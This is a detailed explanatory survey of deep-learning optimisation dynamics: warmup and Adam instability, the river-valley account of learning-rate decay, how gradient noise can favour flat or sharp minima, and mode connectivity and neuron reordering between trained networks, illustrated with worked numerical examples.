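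Spikes do more lasting damage under Adam than under SGD. A spike adds very large values to ν, the running average that scales Adam's steps, and with the common averaging factor of 0.999, half of their influence remains after about 700 steps. Adam's steps stay short until that influence fades, which may make it hard to leave the high-loss region. In failed runs, Kalra and Barkeshli often found that whole layers had begun to output zero, so no gradient passed through them.

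Warmup has some effect even on a parabola, where curvature cannot fall. As the learning rate rises, it passes through the value at which a single step removes nearly all of the displacement in a given direction. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) calculates that warmup shrinks the displacement on average as long as the peak rate times the curvature is below about 4.59, although steps at the peak rate are unstable when this product exceeds 2. For curvature 300 and a peak rate of 0.01, the product is 3, so the average warmup step multiplies the displacement by 0.58, while each step at the peak rate doubles it. On a parabola this only delays the instability, but in a real network the delay gives the curvature time to fall. Gradient noise, which the calculation ignores, would shorten the delay.

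The most direct evidence that the route can change comes from experiments that replace warmup with something else:

- Kalra and Barkeshli started Adam's average ν at the squares of the first gradient instead of at zero. This has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by √(1 − 0.999ᵗ) at step t, which is 0.03 at first and 0.8 after 1,000 steps. The change lowered the initial preconditioned sharpness and allowed higher peak rates.
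- *Taming Curvature* (2026) trained language models that began with few layers and gained more during training, which kept the early curvature low. With no learning rate warmup at all, these models converged as well as models with a standard 2,000-step warmup, and training was more stable.

Part of the steepness under Adam thus comes from how the optimiser scales its steps, and part from the network's depth. Zhou and colleagues saw spikes with Muon, which suggests that Adam's scaling is not the whole cause. None of this evidence shows that a network must pass through a steep region to reach a good solution.

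In *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems* (2014), Goodfellow and colleagues trained several kinds of network and computed the loss at many points on the straight line from the initial weights to the final ones. The loss usually fell smoothly all the way, which might seem to show that there are no steep regions to cross. A convolutional network had one low, wide rise near the start of the line, and a generative model had a second, poor minimum on the line, which the actual training run had passed around.

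These results describe the height of the loss, not its curvature. In the two-weight model, the loss falls from 0.5 to 0 along the line from (10, 0) to (10, 0.1). But the curvature along that line is 100, so one step from (10, 0) with a learning rate of 0.03 overshoots the minimum and raises the loss to 2. A plot along a line also leaves out any steep walls on either side of it, and, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, real runs don't follow the line. Their result is good evidence that a downhill path exists, but it doesn't show how large a step gradient descent can take along that path without overshooting.

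### Early flattening and progressive sharpening

Early flattening and progressive sharpening mostly occur at different times in the same run, although Zhou and colleagues describe them as contrary. According to Kalra and colleagues, sharpness typically drops at the start of training, then rises until it reaches the stability limit. The drop can be so brief that measurements spread across a whole run barely show it.

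How the curvature first changes depends on where it starts. If it starts above the limit, the run fails unless the curvature falls. If it starts below the limit, it may rise at once, as in small full-batch runs from flat starting points, or fall for a while even though the limit doesn't force it to. In the transformers that Zhou and colleagues trained, sharpness jumps from almost nothing at the first update and then declines.

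The learning rate schedule also affects sharpness. In the small language models that Kalra and colleagues trained, the rising learning rate during warmup lowered the stability limit and pushed the preconditioned sharpness down with it. The loss landscape can therefore flatten during warmup even if training persistently tends to sharpen it, because the falling limit overrides that tendency.

This also limits a theory of warmup that assumes curvature falls along with the loss. *Why Do We Need Warm-up?* (2025) uses this assumption to derive a learning rate that rises as the loss falls, and the resulting schedule matched a tuned linear warmup on language and vision tasks. The assumption holds only during early flattening. It fails at the first step in the models of Zhou and colleagues, where the loss is high but the sharpness is close to zero, and again later, when the loss keeps falling while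 curvature rises.

### The river valley

After the early phase, a run can spend most of its steps moving slowly downhill while bouncing between steep walls. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) call this landscape a river valley in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*. The river is a curve along the valley floor where the gradient points exactly in the flattest direction of the Hessian, and the other directions are the walls.

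A schedule that has become common for language models warms up the learning rate, holds it constant for most of the run, and lowers it quickly over roughly the last tenth. During the constant stretch, the loss is higher than under a schedule that lowers the learning rate gradually, but it drops sharply during the decay and often finishes lower.

A valley with one wall direction x and one floor direction y shows why:

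L(x, y) = ½ · 100 · x² − 0.1y

The walls have curvature 100 and the floor has slope 0.1. Suppose the gradient across the valley contains random noise with standard deviation 1. Each step then moves y by 0.1η, which lowers the loss by 0.01η. Across the valley, a step multiplies x by 1 − 100η and adds η times the noise. The variance V of x settles where these two effects balance:

V = (1 − 100η)²V + η²

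Solving for V and multiplying by ½ · 100 gives the average excess loss from bouncing, η/(2(2 − 100η)). These are the results for a run of 1,000 steps that starts on the floor:

| Learning rate | Fall in loss along the floor | Excess loss from bouncing | Net fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.095 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0003 | 0.0097 |

The higher rate covers ten times the distance and adds only a small excess to the loss. A real network has many steep directions, however, and each adds its own excess. With 20 identical wall directions, the excess at the higher rate is 0.1, which cancels the entire reduction in loss from progress along the floor. That run then appears to have learned nothing, while the run at the lower rate shows a small gain of about 0.005.

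Lowering the learning rate at the end of training reveals progress that the bouncing had hidden. Suppose a run takes 900 steps at 0.01 and then 100 steps at 0.001. Movement along the valley floor lowers the loss by 0.091 over the run. Within a few dozen steps of the rate cut, the bouncing shrinks until it adds only about 0.005 to the loss. The net fall is 0.086, about 18 times that of a run at the low rate throughout. Decaying late and quickly is better because each step at the low rate covers only a tenth of the distance.

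When the learning rate is far below the stability limit, each wall direction contributes an excess loss of about η/4, whatever its curvature. A steeper wall keeps the run closer to the floor, but a given displacement raises the loss more, and the two effects cancel. Near the limit they no longer cancel, and steeper walls contribute more. At a learning rate of 0.01, a wall of curvature 190 contributes 0.05, ten times as much as a wall of curvature 100. Wen and colleagues prove more generally that the excess loss is proportional to the learning rate, the noise variance and the number of wall directions, although the coefficient in their theorem is twice the one calculated here.

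### Evidence for the valley and its limits

Wen and colleagues looked for the valley in a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights. They computed the loss along the straight line between checkpoints saved after 20 billion and 25 billion tokens. When the learning rate stayed constant between the checkpoints, the loss dipped in the middle of the line, as it would between two points on opposite walls. When the rate decayed, the loss fell steadily from the earlier checkpoint to the later one. These results fit a valley with a river along its floor, but they are weak evidence for the river, since the loss would also dip between two noisy points in any bowl-shaped landscape.

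They also suggest why language data might create such valleys. In a toy language, each city has its own distribution of residents' names, and the model must predict a name from a city. At the best fit, the trace of the Hessian for one city is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities of its names. The trace is about 0.02 if 99% of residents have one name and 1% have another, and 0.5 if the two names are equally common. The loss is therefore flat in directions that correspond to predictable facts and steep in those that correspond to uncertain choices.

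To test this, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on sentences about such cities, once with a constant learning rate and once with a decaying one. The decay lowered the loss more for cities with more varied names (rank correlation 0.39). The constant rate was slightly better for the predictable cities. The correlation is moderate, and the sentences are far simpler than ordinary text.

The picture also led to a practical learning-rate schedule. If the decay also makes progress along the valley floor, there is no reason to discard it when training continues. Wen and colleagues trained models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights in which the learning rate decayed at 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens and jumped back to its high value after each of the first two. At all three endpoints, the loss of one such run was within 0.006 of the loss of a separate run whose learning rate declined gradually to that endpoint. Varying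 the length of the decay between 8% and 12% of the run hardly mattered, but starting it right after a loss spike typically raised the final loss by 0.01 or more.

As a theory, the river valley simplifies a great deal:

- The river has a single dimension, and the results for noisy training also require it to be straight. Real networks have a vast number of flat directions, and Wen and colleagues leave that case to future work.
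- Noise acts only across the valley and is equally strong in every wall direction. Under squared error, by contrast, noise is strongest where curvature is highest and fades as the network fits the data.
- The theorem for gradient descent covers only small learning rates. If wall curvatures range from 10 to 100, it applies below 0.0005, whereas the stability limit is 0.02.
- The walls keep nearly the same curvature, so the theory leaves out both progressive sharpening and the narrowing of the valley when the learning rate decays.

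Besides noise, overshooting at the edge of stability may make the weights swing across the valley in real runs. The loss falls when the learning rate decays in either case, so we can't tell the two causes apart from the loss curve alone.

### Batch size and the later shape of the valley

In the river valley, larger batches also reduce the bouncing, because they average out the noise. Zhou and colleagues studied this later phase by training their 170-million-weight model for 20,480 steps with batches of between 0.49 million and 7.8 million tokens. Runs with larger batches ended at a lower loss but in a narrower basin, where the loss rose faster along a random direction. The difference in width may partly reflect how far training had progressed, because all the runs took the same number of steps and the one with the largest batches had therefore processed 16 times as much text as the one with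 the smallest.

They explain the trade-off between depth and width with a noise level τ that is proportional to η/B, the learning rate divided by the batch size. In the long run, the probability of finding the weights near a minimum with loss L and Hessian H is proportional to

exp(−L/τ) / √(det H)

where det H is the product of the eigenvalues. Compare a sharp minimum with loss 0 and curvature 100 to a flat one with loss 0.01 and curvature 1, in a model with one weight. At τ = 0.01, the weights are about 3.7 times as likely to be near the flat minimum. At τ = 0.001, they are over 2,000 times as likely to be near the sharp one. Low noise thus favours depth, and high noise favours width.

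The formula requires strong assumptions. The learning rate must be vanishingly small, the noise must be equally strong in every direction after the optimiser's rescaling, and the run must last long enough for the parameters to move repeatedly between minima. Every eigenvalue must also be positive, because a single zero eigenvalue makes the expression infinite, and overparameterised networks have many zero eigenvalues.

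Experiments supported the prediction that only η/B matters. After 10 billion tokens, Zhou and colleagues either divided the learning rate by 16, multiplied the batch size by 16, or divided the learning rate by four and multiplied the batch size by four. The three loss curves were nearly identical, while dividing only the learning rate by four gave a different curve. The simpler river-valley calculation also predicts this agreement, because the excess loss from bouncing and the progress per token along the valley floor are both proportional to η/B.

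The river valley may also account for a result that Zhou and colleagues could not fully explain. They increased the batch size at different points in training, and all the runs ended up on the same loss curve when compared at equal numbers of steps. In the valley, the distance travelled along the floor depends on the learning rate and the number of steps but not on the batch size, and the bouncing soon settles at a new level after the batch size changes.

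Large batches early in training therefore use more text without moving the run further along the valley floor. Zhou and colleagues instead began with batches of 0.49 million tokens and quadrupled them whenever progress slowed. Their run used about a quarter as much text as one with batches of 7.8 million tokens throughout, and reached nearly the same final loss.

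## Does gradient noise favour flat solutions?

Gradient noise often pushes training towards flatter solutions, even among solutions with equal loss. It makes the weights swing across the valley they are in, which pushes them towards lower curvature, as overshooting does at the edge of stability. But the size of the swings depends on the noise, which depends on the data. In some networks with several outputs, noise moves the weights towards sharper solutions instead.

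### The entropic force

Di Carlo and colleagues illustrate the push with two weights, x and y, and the loss

L = ½g(y)x²

The loss is zero all along the line x = 0, and g(y) is the curvature across that line. Without noise, gradient descent can stop anywhere on the line. We now add random noise to both weights, equally strong in every direction. The temperature T measures the strength of the noise. Over a training time t (the number of steps times the learning rate), the noise alone would give each weight a variance of 2Tt.

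1. Across the valley, the kicks spread x out and the slope gx pulls it back. The two balance when the variance of x is T/g.
2. The slope along the valley is ½g′x², where g′ is the rate at which the curvature changes with y. Averaged over the swings, the force on y is therefore −(T/2)g′/g, which points towards lower curvature.
3. A loss of (T/2) ln g along the valley would exert the same force. Physicists call such a stand-in an effective potential.
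4. In the long run, the probability density is proportional to exp(−potential/T), which here is g^(−1/2).

The second step assumes that x settles much faster than y moves. Integrating exp(−L/T) over x gives an effective potential of (T/2) ln g, so the density is proportional to 1/√g. Di Carlo and colleagues omit the factor of ½ and print the potential as T ln g, which would make the density proportional to 1/g.

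Physicists call this force entropic because it comes from the valley's width, not from a difference in loss. The preference is mild when only one direction is steep. A place with curvature 100 is then a tenth as likely as a place with curvature 1. The factors for separate directions multiply, so doubling the curvature in 100 directions cuts the density by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. The product of these factors is the term 1/√(det H) in the formula that Zhou and colleagues used for language models.

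When the loss is equal everywhere, the temperature cancels out of the density, so more noise speeds up the drift but does not make the final density favour any solution more strongly. Temperature affects the density only when the solutions differ in loss, as in the earlier trade-off between depth and width.

The sharp part of a valley can also hold much of the probability, despite its low density, if it is long enough. In the two-weight model, with loss ½(ab − 1)², the density per unit length along the curve ab = 1 is proportional to 1/√(a² + b²), so it is highest at the flattest minimum, (1, 1). But the curve is infinitely long, and the stretch from a = 1 to a = 10 has the same probability as the much sharper stretch from a = 10 to a = 100, as does each further tenfold increase in a. Noise of equal strength in all directions therefore never confines the weights to the flat part.

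### How real gradient noise differs

To estimate a temperature for SGD, suppose the gradient of a single example has variance C around the average. A step with learning rate η and batch size B then adds noise with variance η²C/B to the weights. If each step counts as η units of training time, matching this noise to a variance of 2T per unit time gives T = ηC/(2B), or 0.005 for η = 0.1, B = 10 and C = 1. Huang and Deng caution that the scaling with η/B leaves out momentum, which multiplies the temperature by 1/(1 − m) for momentum m, and that it does not hold for large batches.

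A single temperature describes SGD noise poorly because the noise is much stronger in some directions than in others. In *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020) found a correlation of up to 0.999 between the entries of the noise covariance and those of the Hessian in a small trained classifier of handwritten digits. Ahmed and colleagues similarly found that the noise covariance was nearly proportional to the Fisher information matrix, but the constant of proportionality did not match their theory.

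The noise also varies across the loss landscape, and under squared error it shrinks as the network fits its data. Researchers disagree about whether it has heavy tails, meaning occasional very large kicks. Earlier work that found such tails pooled the noise across all the weights. Xie and colleagues argue that this mixes weights with very different noise levels, and that the noise across batches looks Gaussian when each batch has more than about 16 examples. SGD also may not settle into the equilibrium that the entropic argument assumes. Huang and Deng describe probability currents that keep circulating after the loss has levelled off, so exp(−L/T) is not generally the right long-run density.

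Noise proportional to the curvature pushes more strongly towards flat regions than uniform noise does. Suppose the temperature across the valley is cg, where g is the curvature and c is a constant. The variance of x, the position across the valley, is then c everywhere. The average force on y, the position along the valley, is −½cg′, which gives an effective potential of ½cg. This potential grows linearly with the curvature, whereas under uniform noise it grows with the logarithm of the curvature. The valley floor has no curvature along y, so there is no noise in that direction to scatter y back towards sharper regions.

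This effect can be calculated exactly in the two-weight model with label noise, where a fresh random error with variance σ² is added to the desired output at every step. Each step still multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²e², but the error e now includes the label noise, so the imbalance keeps shrinking. In a run from (2, 0.5) with η = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, the imbalance halves roughly every 6,000 steps and the weights drift to the flattest minimum, (1, 1).

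The labels have to change at every step for this to work. If the network trains on labels that were corrupted only once and fits them exactly, e goes to zero and the drift stops. Huang and Deng also warn against treating the drift as a universal law, because what it favours depends on the model.

### Escaping from sharp minima

The drift along a valley needs a connected set of solutions. If a loss barrier separates two minima, noise has to carry the weights over it, and the average wait determines where a run spends its time. For one weight and noise of equal strength everywhere, a classical formula from physics gives an average wait of

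(2π/√(H_a·|H_b|)) · exp(ΔL/T)

where H_a is the curvature at the minimum, H_b the curvature at the top of the barrier and ΔL the height of the barrier. Halving H_a lengthens the wait by a factor of only √2.

Xie and colleagues derived the corresponding formula for noise with covariance H/B:

(2π/|H_b|) · exp[(2BΔL/η) · (s/H_a + (1 − s)/|H_b|)]

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the path. The curvature of the minimum is now inside the exponential because a sharper valley is also a hotter one. Take η = 0.1, B = 10, a barrier of 0.5, s = ½ and |H_b| = 10. The exponent is 10 for a minimum of curvature 10 and 15 for one of curvature 5, so halving the curvature lengthens the wait about 150-fold. Doubling the batch size doubles the exponent, and the wait at the sharper minimum grows about 22,000-fold. Xie and colleagues conclude that training with large batches cannot search for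 flat minima in a realistic time.

They tested the formula on a ten-dimensional test function and on networks with ten neurons per layer, repeating each escape 100 times. To vary the sharpness, they rescaled the weights so that the whole Hessian grew by a factor k. As predicted, the logarithm of the escape rate was linear in 1/k, in the batch size B and in 1/η, where η is the learning rate, for escapes that took between 50 and 100,000 steps. This is good evidence that the escape rate depends exponentially on these quantities. But the rescaling changes the curvature at both the minimum and the top of the barrier, so it does not isolate the effect of a flat minimum.

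The formula also assumes that noise persists at the minimum, that it is weak enough for escapes to be rare, and that a parabola describes the loss near the minimum and the barrier. The first assumption fails for a network that nearly fits its data under squared error, where the noise is proportional to the loss. The temperature in the valley is then about ηLH/B, and the exponential turns into a power:

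wait ∝ (L_b/L_a)^(B/(ηH))

with L_b the loss at the top of the barrier and L_a the loss at the minimum. Huang and Deng credit Mori and colleagues with the full version, which also depends on the number of large Hessian eigenvalues. Flat minima still have a large advantage. If the loss at the barrier is ten times that at the minimum and B/(ηH) is 3, the factor is 1,000. At half the curvature it is a million. If the loss at the minimum is exactly zero, there is no noise and the weights never leave, unless the minimum is unstable.

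### Exploring, then freezing

Escape theories describe a training run that has already settled into a valley. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* that noise determines the valley earlier in training, while the barriers between valleys are still low.

In one experiment, a small network was trained on handwritten digits with SGD, and copies taken at various steps were trained further with full-batch gradient descent. Without gradient noise, each copy moves to the bottom of the valley it is already in, so its endpoint identifies that valley. Copies taken later reached flatter endpoints with lower test loss. Flatness was measured as the inverse of the geometric mean of the ten largest Hessian eigenvalues.

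Yang and colleagues compared the test images that two copies misclassified to judge whether the copies had reached the same valley. If two networks each misclassify 200 images and share 150 of them, at least one network misclassifies 250 images in total, so the similarity is 150/250 = 0.6. All copies from a certain step onward made nearly the same mistakes. Yang and colleagues call this step the freezing time, and it usually came no later than the first step with perfect training accuracy.

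They repeated the experiment with learning rates from 0.002 to 0.1 and batches of 10 to 500, running each setting 20 times from the same starting weights. Stronger noise, measured by η/B, delayed freezing, spread the final solutions more widely and made them flatter on average. Average test accuracy barely changed, though the best of the 20 runs improved.

The experiment shows convincingly that runs settle into a solution early and that noise delays this. It is weaker evidence that moving between valleys causes the flatness. Rescaling the weights changes the curvature measure, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The measure also falls as a classifier becomes more confident, which can happen without any change of valley.

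They explain this with a model of two equally deep valleys, one flatter than the other, in which the noise is proportional to the curvature. As training proceeds, both valleys flatten and the barrier between them rises. Suppose the sharp valley has four times the curvature of the flat one, and let E be the barrier height divided by the temperature in the sharp valley. While the weights can still move freely between the valleys, the odds of finding them in the flat one are about 2·exp(3E), or roughly 800 to 1 for E = 2.

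Doubling the noise halves E and lowers those odds to about 40 to 1, so at any fixed stage of training, more noise weakens the preference for the flat valley. But more noise also keeps the weights hopping between valleys until later in training, when the barrier is higher. In Yang and colleagues' approximation, this delay has the larger effect, and doubling the noise multiplies the final odds by about 2.8. In their simulations, stronger noise also sent more runs to the flat valley. Every valley in the model is stable, so this bias does not depend on the instability that drives SGD out of sharp minima at high learning rates.

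### Noise that selects the sharper solution

All these arguments depend on the noise being strongest where the average loss curves most, or at least equally strong everywhere. Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima*, constructed a landscape that breaks this condition. It has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and four minima. For one choice of constants, the Hessian trace is 7 at the two minima with w₂ = 0 and 13 at the two with w₁ = 0.

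Each example also adds ½bw₁² to the loss or subtracts it, with equal probability. These terms cancel in the average loss, so they don't change its curvature, but they create gradient noise proportional to w₁. This noise persists at the flatter minima and vanishes at the sharper ones, so with a suitable b, any run that converges must end at a sharper minimum. Ziyin and colleagues describe their constructions as toy examples far from practice, but in general, noise drives the weights away from regions where the gradient is noisy, whether or not those regions are sharp.

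Xu and colleagues found the same effect without a contrived term, in deep linear networks, which multiply the input by one weight matrix after another. They start from earlier work showing that SGD with a small learning rate behaves roughly as if it were minimising

L(θ) + (η/4) · (average of ‖batch gradient‖²)

At a minimum the full gradient is zero, so the second term measures only how much the gradients vary between batches. Xu and colleagues call it the gradient fluctuation. With full batches it is zero at every minimum, so it doesn't favour any of them. With small batches and η close to zero, the combined objective is lowest at the minima with the least fluctuation. In the two-weight model with label noise, the extra term is (η/4)σ²(a² + b²), which equals the earlier effective potential ½cg. With a single output, reducing fluctuation is therefore equivalent to reducing curvature.

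### Two outputs, worked through

When a network has two outputs, the labels for one can be noisier than the labels for the other. Suppose the two inputs are independent with variance 1, and each label is the matching input plus random noise whose variance is s₁ for the first output and s₂ for the second. The network has two layers, W₁ and W₂, each a two-by-two matrix, and its loss is lowest whenever W₂W₁ is the identity matrix.

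Up to a rotation of the hidden neurons, the solution with the least fluctuation has diagonal matrices. Write a₁ and a₂ for the diagonal of W₁, and b₁ and b₂ for that of W₂, with a₁b₁ = a₂b₂ = 1. The other four weights are zero but still contribute gradients and curvature. For batches of one, this gives

trace = 2(a₁² + a₂² + b₁² + b₂²)

fluctuation = (s₁ + s₂)(a₁² + a₂²) + 2(s₁b₁² + s₂b₂²)

If both variances are 1, the two formulas are identical, and both are smallest when every a and b is 1. The trace is then 8, the lowest possible. If the variances are 1 and 0.01, the formulas differ. Setting the derivatives of the fluctuation to zero gives a₁⁴ = 2s₁/(s₁ + s₂) and a₂⁴ = 2s₂/(s₁ + s₂), which leads to these values:

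| Solution, for variances 1 and 0.01 | a₁, b₁ | a₂, b₂ | Fluctuation | Trace | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattest | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 4.04 | 8 | 2 |
| Least fluctuation | 1.19, 0.84 | 0.38, 2.67 | 3.13 | 18.7 | 8.5 |

The cross-connections cause the difference. Each hidden neuron feeds both outputs, so a strong signal in the second neuron also multiplies the large noise of the first output. A small a₂ reduces this noise but requires a large b₂, which multiplies only the small noise of the second output. Curvature under squared error does not depend on label noise, so the low noise does not reduce b₂'s contribution to the curvature, and the solution is sharper.

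The effect has no upper bound. If the second variance is 0.0001, the trace is about 146. Xu and colleagues proved that, for any depth, the trace grows at least as fast as √κ and at most as fast as κ, where κ is the largest noise variance divided by the smallest. The least-fluctuation solution is the flattest only if the noise is equal in all outputs and uncorrelated between them.

Their theory also predicts that training reaches the same final sharpness wherever it starts, and runs from very different starting scales did converge to the same value. Sharpness rises in runs that start below this value and falls in runs that start above it, so the direction of change alone doesn't show which kind of solution the noise favours.

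### Tests beyond linear networks

Xu and colleagues first tested three-layer linear networks. When the label noise was equal in both outputs, the trace settled at the predicted minimum. When the noise had a standard deviation of 10 in one output and 0.1 in the other, the trace kept rising until they switched to gradient descent with very large batches. This result links the sharpening to gradient noise and distinguishes it from the progressive sharpening of full-batch training.

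They then trained small nonlinear networks to imitate larger ones:

- A ReLU network with 4 hidden neurons learned from one with 100, with noise of standard deviation 3 in one output and either 3 or 0.03 in the other.
- A simplified transformer, with one attention layer and eight outputs, had noise of standard deviation 4 in one output and either 4 or 0.04 in the rest.
- A recurrent network, which processes its input step by step, also had 4 hidden neurons and a teacher with 100.

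Xu and colleagues also trained a ReLU classifier on handwritten digits with more label noise in five classes than in the other five. Uneven noise led to sharper solutions in every case, under both squared error and cross-entropy. The effect levelled off when the noise became extremely uneven, which they attribute to runs that were too short to reach the sharpest solutions.

These nonlinear tests are less decisive than the linear one. To make the noise uneven, the experimenters reduced it in some outputs, so the uneven runs also had less noise in total. If noise always favoured flatness, those runs would still be expected to reach sharper solutions. Holding the total noise constant would separate the effect of unevenness from the effect of less noise. Under cross-entropy, changing the label noise also changes the probabilities that the network should predict, which affects the curvature of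 even the best solution.

### The assumptions behind the disagreement

The theories make different assumptions about the noise and about how solutions are connected:

| Theory | Noise | Arrangement of solutions | What the noise favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropic force (Di Carlo and colleagues) | Equal in all directions | One connected valley | Low curvature across the valley |
| Escape (Xie and colleagues) | Proportional to the Hessian | Separate valleys, fixed barriers | Low curvature along the escape path |
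| Freezing (Yang and colleagues) | Proportional to the Hessian | Separate valleys, rising barriers | The flatter valley |
| Least fluctuation (Xu and colleagues) | Label noise that differs between outputs | One connected set of minima | Small gradient fluctuation |

The main disagreement is over whether the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian. Under squared error, let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, and Σ the covariance of the output errors. Near a minimum, the Hessian is the average of JᵀJ, while the noise covariance for single examples is the average of JᵀΣJ. If the output errors are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the two are proportional and noise favours a low Hessian trace. Otherwise they may not be proportional, as in the worked example. Earlier proofs that label noise favours flat solutions covered networks with a single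 output, where the two are always proportional.

With cross-entropy loss, the noise covariance equals the Hessian if the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies of the labels for every input. This holds even if some predictions are much more certain than others. For example, if a network gives one of two classes a probability of 0.9, the variance of the error in that probability and the curvature of the loss with respect to the class score are both 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

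This casts doubt on Xu and colleagues' suggestion that transformer language models sharpen during training because words such as "the" are easy to predict while nouns and verbs are not. In a model with accurate probabilities, this difference in difficulty affects the curvature and the noise equally, so it does not make the noise favour sharper solutions. The suggestion could still hold for a model whose probabilities are systematically wrong.

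The theories also apply to different learning rates and lengths of training. Xu and colleagues' result requires a very small learning rate and enough time to drift along the set of minima. They note that larger rates might suppress the sharpening, and the stability limit means that some suppression is certain. In the worked example, a learning rate of 0.5 gives a limit of 4, so a run at that rate could not stay at the least-fluctuation solution, which has a sharpness of 8.5.

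## Barriers between solutions and when the final basin is fixed

Two networks trained from different starting points usually end in different basins, so the loss rises steeply along the straight line between them. Curved paths often join the same two solutions with almost no rise in loss, but training does not follow them. Small differences early in a run determine which basin it ends in, and this soon becomes hard to change, perhaps partly because curvature rises along the curved paths.

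The two-weight model with loss ½(ab − 1)² shows how a curved path can avoid a barrier. Its minima (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both have zero loss. On the straight line between them, the loss peaks at 0.16 at the midpoint (1.25, 1.25), where ab is 1.56. The loss barrier of a path is its highest loss minus the average loss at its two ends, so the straight line has a barrier of 0.16. The curve ab = 1 also connects the two minima, and its barrier is zero. On a path made of two straight pieces that meet at (1, 1), the loss never exceeds 0.008.

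### Curved paths between trained networks

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) found low-loss paths between large image classifiers in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*. They trained two networks from different random starts and joined them by a path with a single bend. They kept the ends fixed and trained the bend, moving it at each step to lower the loss at a random point on the path. Training loss and test error were nearly constant along the finished paths. But on the straight line between two VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10, test error reached 90%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

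Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) independently reached the same conclusion in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*. Their method, AutoNEB, comes from chemistry, where it finds the easiest route between two arrangements of a molecule:

1. Place a few points, called pivots, at equal distances along the straight line between the two solutions.
2. Move each pivot downhill, but only at right angles to the path, so that it cannot slide towards one of the ends.
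3. Space the pivots evenly again.
4. Add a pivot wherever the loss between two neighbours is much higher than their own losses suggest, and repeat.

They applied it to ten solutions for each type of network. These are some of the averages:

| Network and data | Training loss at the solutions | Highest training loss on the path | Test error, solutions → path |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 0.543 | 0.638 | 21.4% → 23.6% |
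| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 8.5% → 8.9% |
| DenseNet-40, CIFAR-10 | 0.0008 | 0.0046 | 5.6% → 6.0% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 0.043 | 0.298 | 30.3% → 32.4% |

An untrained network has a loss of about 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100, so even the last barrier is low by comparison. The measured barriers are upper bounds, because AutoNEB can miss a lower route. Barriers shrank as networks got wider and especially as they got deeper, which fits the earlier argument that spare neurons let a network rearrange itself without losing accuracy.

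Rescaling the weights also produces paths of constant loss, but all the networks along such a path make the same predictions. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of one endpoint with those of a point 40% of the way along their path. The combined error was already as low as that of the two independently trained endpoints together, so the networks along their path must make different predictions. More than one such path can join the same two networks. Two searches between a pair of VGG-16 networks that were 50 apart found paths whose bends were 29.6 apart.

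### Splitting one run into two

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) tested when in training a network's final basin is fixed. They trained a network for k steps, copied it, and trained both copies to the end with different random data orders and image augmentations. They then measured the error at 30 points on the straight line between the two trained networks' weights. If the error rose by less than 2 percentage points, they counted the run as stable from step k.

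When they split the runs at the very start, only the smallest network, a classifier of handwritten digits, was stable. For the others, the error between the two copies rose to the level of random guessing. Every network became stable later on, however (an epoch is one pass through the training data, and ImageNet is a collection of over a million photographs):

| Network | Data | Stable from | Share of training |
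|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | Epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Epoch 18 | 20% |

A late split also leaves the copies less time to drift apart, which could produce the same pattern. Frankle and colleagues tested this on the two CIFAR-10 networks by training the copies for a full-length run after the split, with the learning rate schedule restarted. The results did not change, so the pattern depends on the state of the network at the split.

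The dates in the table for the ImageNet networks depend on which error is measured. The table uses test error. On training error, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any split that Frankle and colleagues tried. Stability here means only that ordinary training noise no longer moves the run to another basin. The two copies still end with different weights, and a larger disturbance might send them to different basins.

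### Reordering the neurons

Part of the barrier between independently trained networks comes from the arbitrary order of their neurons. For example, a network that adds the outputs of two ReLU neurons with incoming weights 1 and −1 computes |x|. Swapping the neurons changes the weights to −1 and 1 but leaves the function the same. Halfway between these two networks, both incoming weights are zero, so the output is zero for every input. This creates a large barrier, which disappears when we swap the neurons back.

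A network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent orderings. Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that most solutions found by SGD would lie in a single basin if the neurons of each were suitably reordered. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) looked for such orderings in *Git Re-Basin*. One of their methods reorders the neurons of network B to bring its weights as close as possible to those of network A. No fast exact solution is known for deep networks, so the algorithm reorders one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, until nothing changes, which takes seconds or minutes. Using this method, they found pairs of independently trained ResNets with no barrier between them on CIFAR-10.

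Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) note in *BUMP* that the demonstration needed networks 16 to 32 times wider than normal and a particular kind of normalisation, though later work relaxed the second requirement. In their experiments with ResNet-20, barriers remained large after reordering at the standard width and at twice that width. However, the line between two well-aligned wide networks can pass through slightly more accurate ones. At 16 times the standard width, moving a tenth of the way towards the other network raised test accuracy by 0.18 percentage points, while moving the same distance in a random direction had no effect.

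For linear networks with invertible weight matrices, Zhao and colleagues proved that any two minima can be connected by a path of minima, possibly curved, after reordering neurons. With two layers, the set of minima has two disconnected pieces, which differ in the sign of the first matrix's determinant. Swapping two neurons flips that sign and so moves a solution from one piece to the other.

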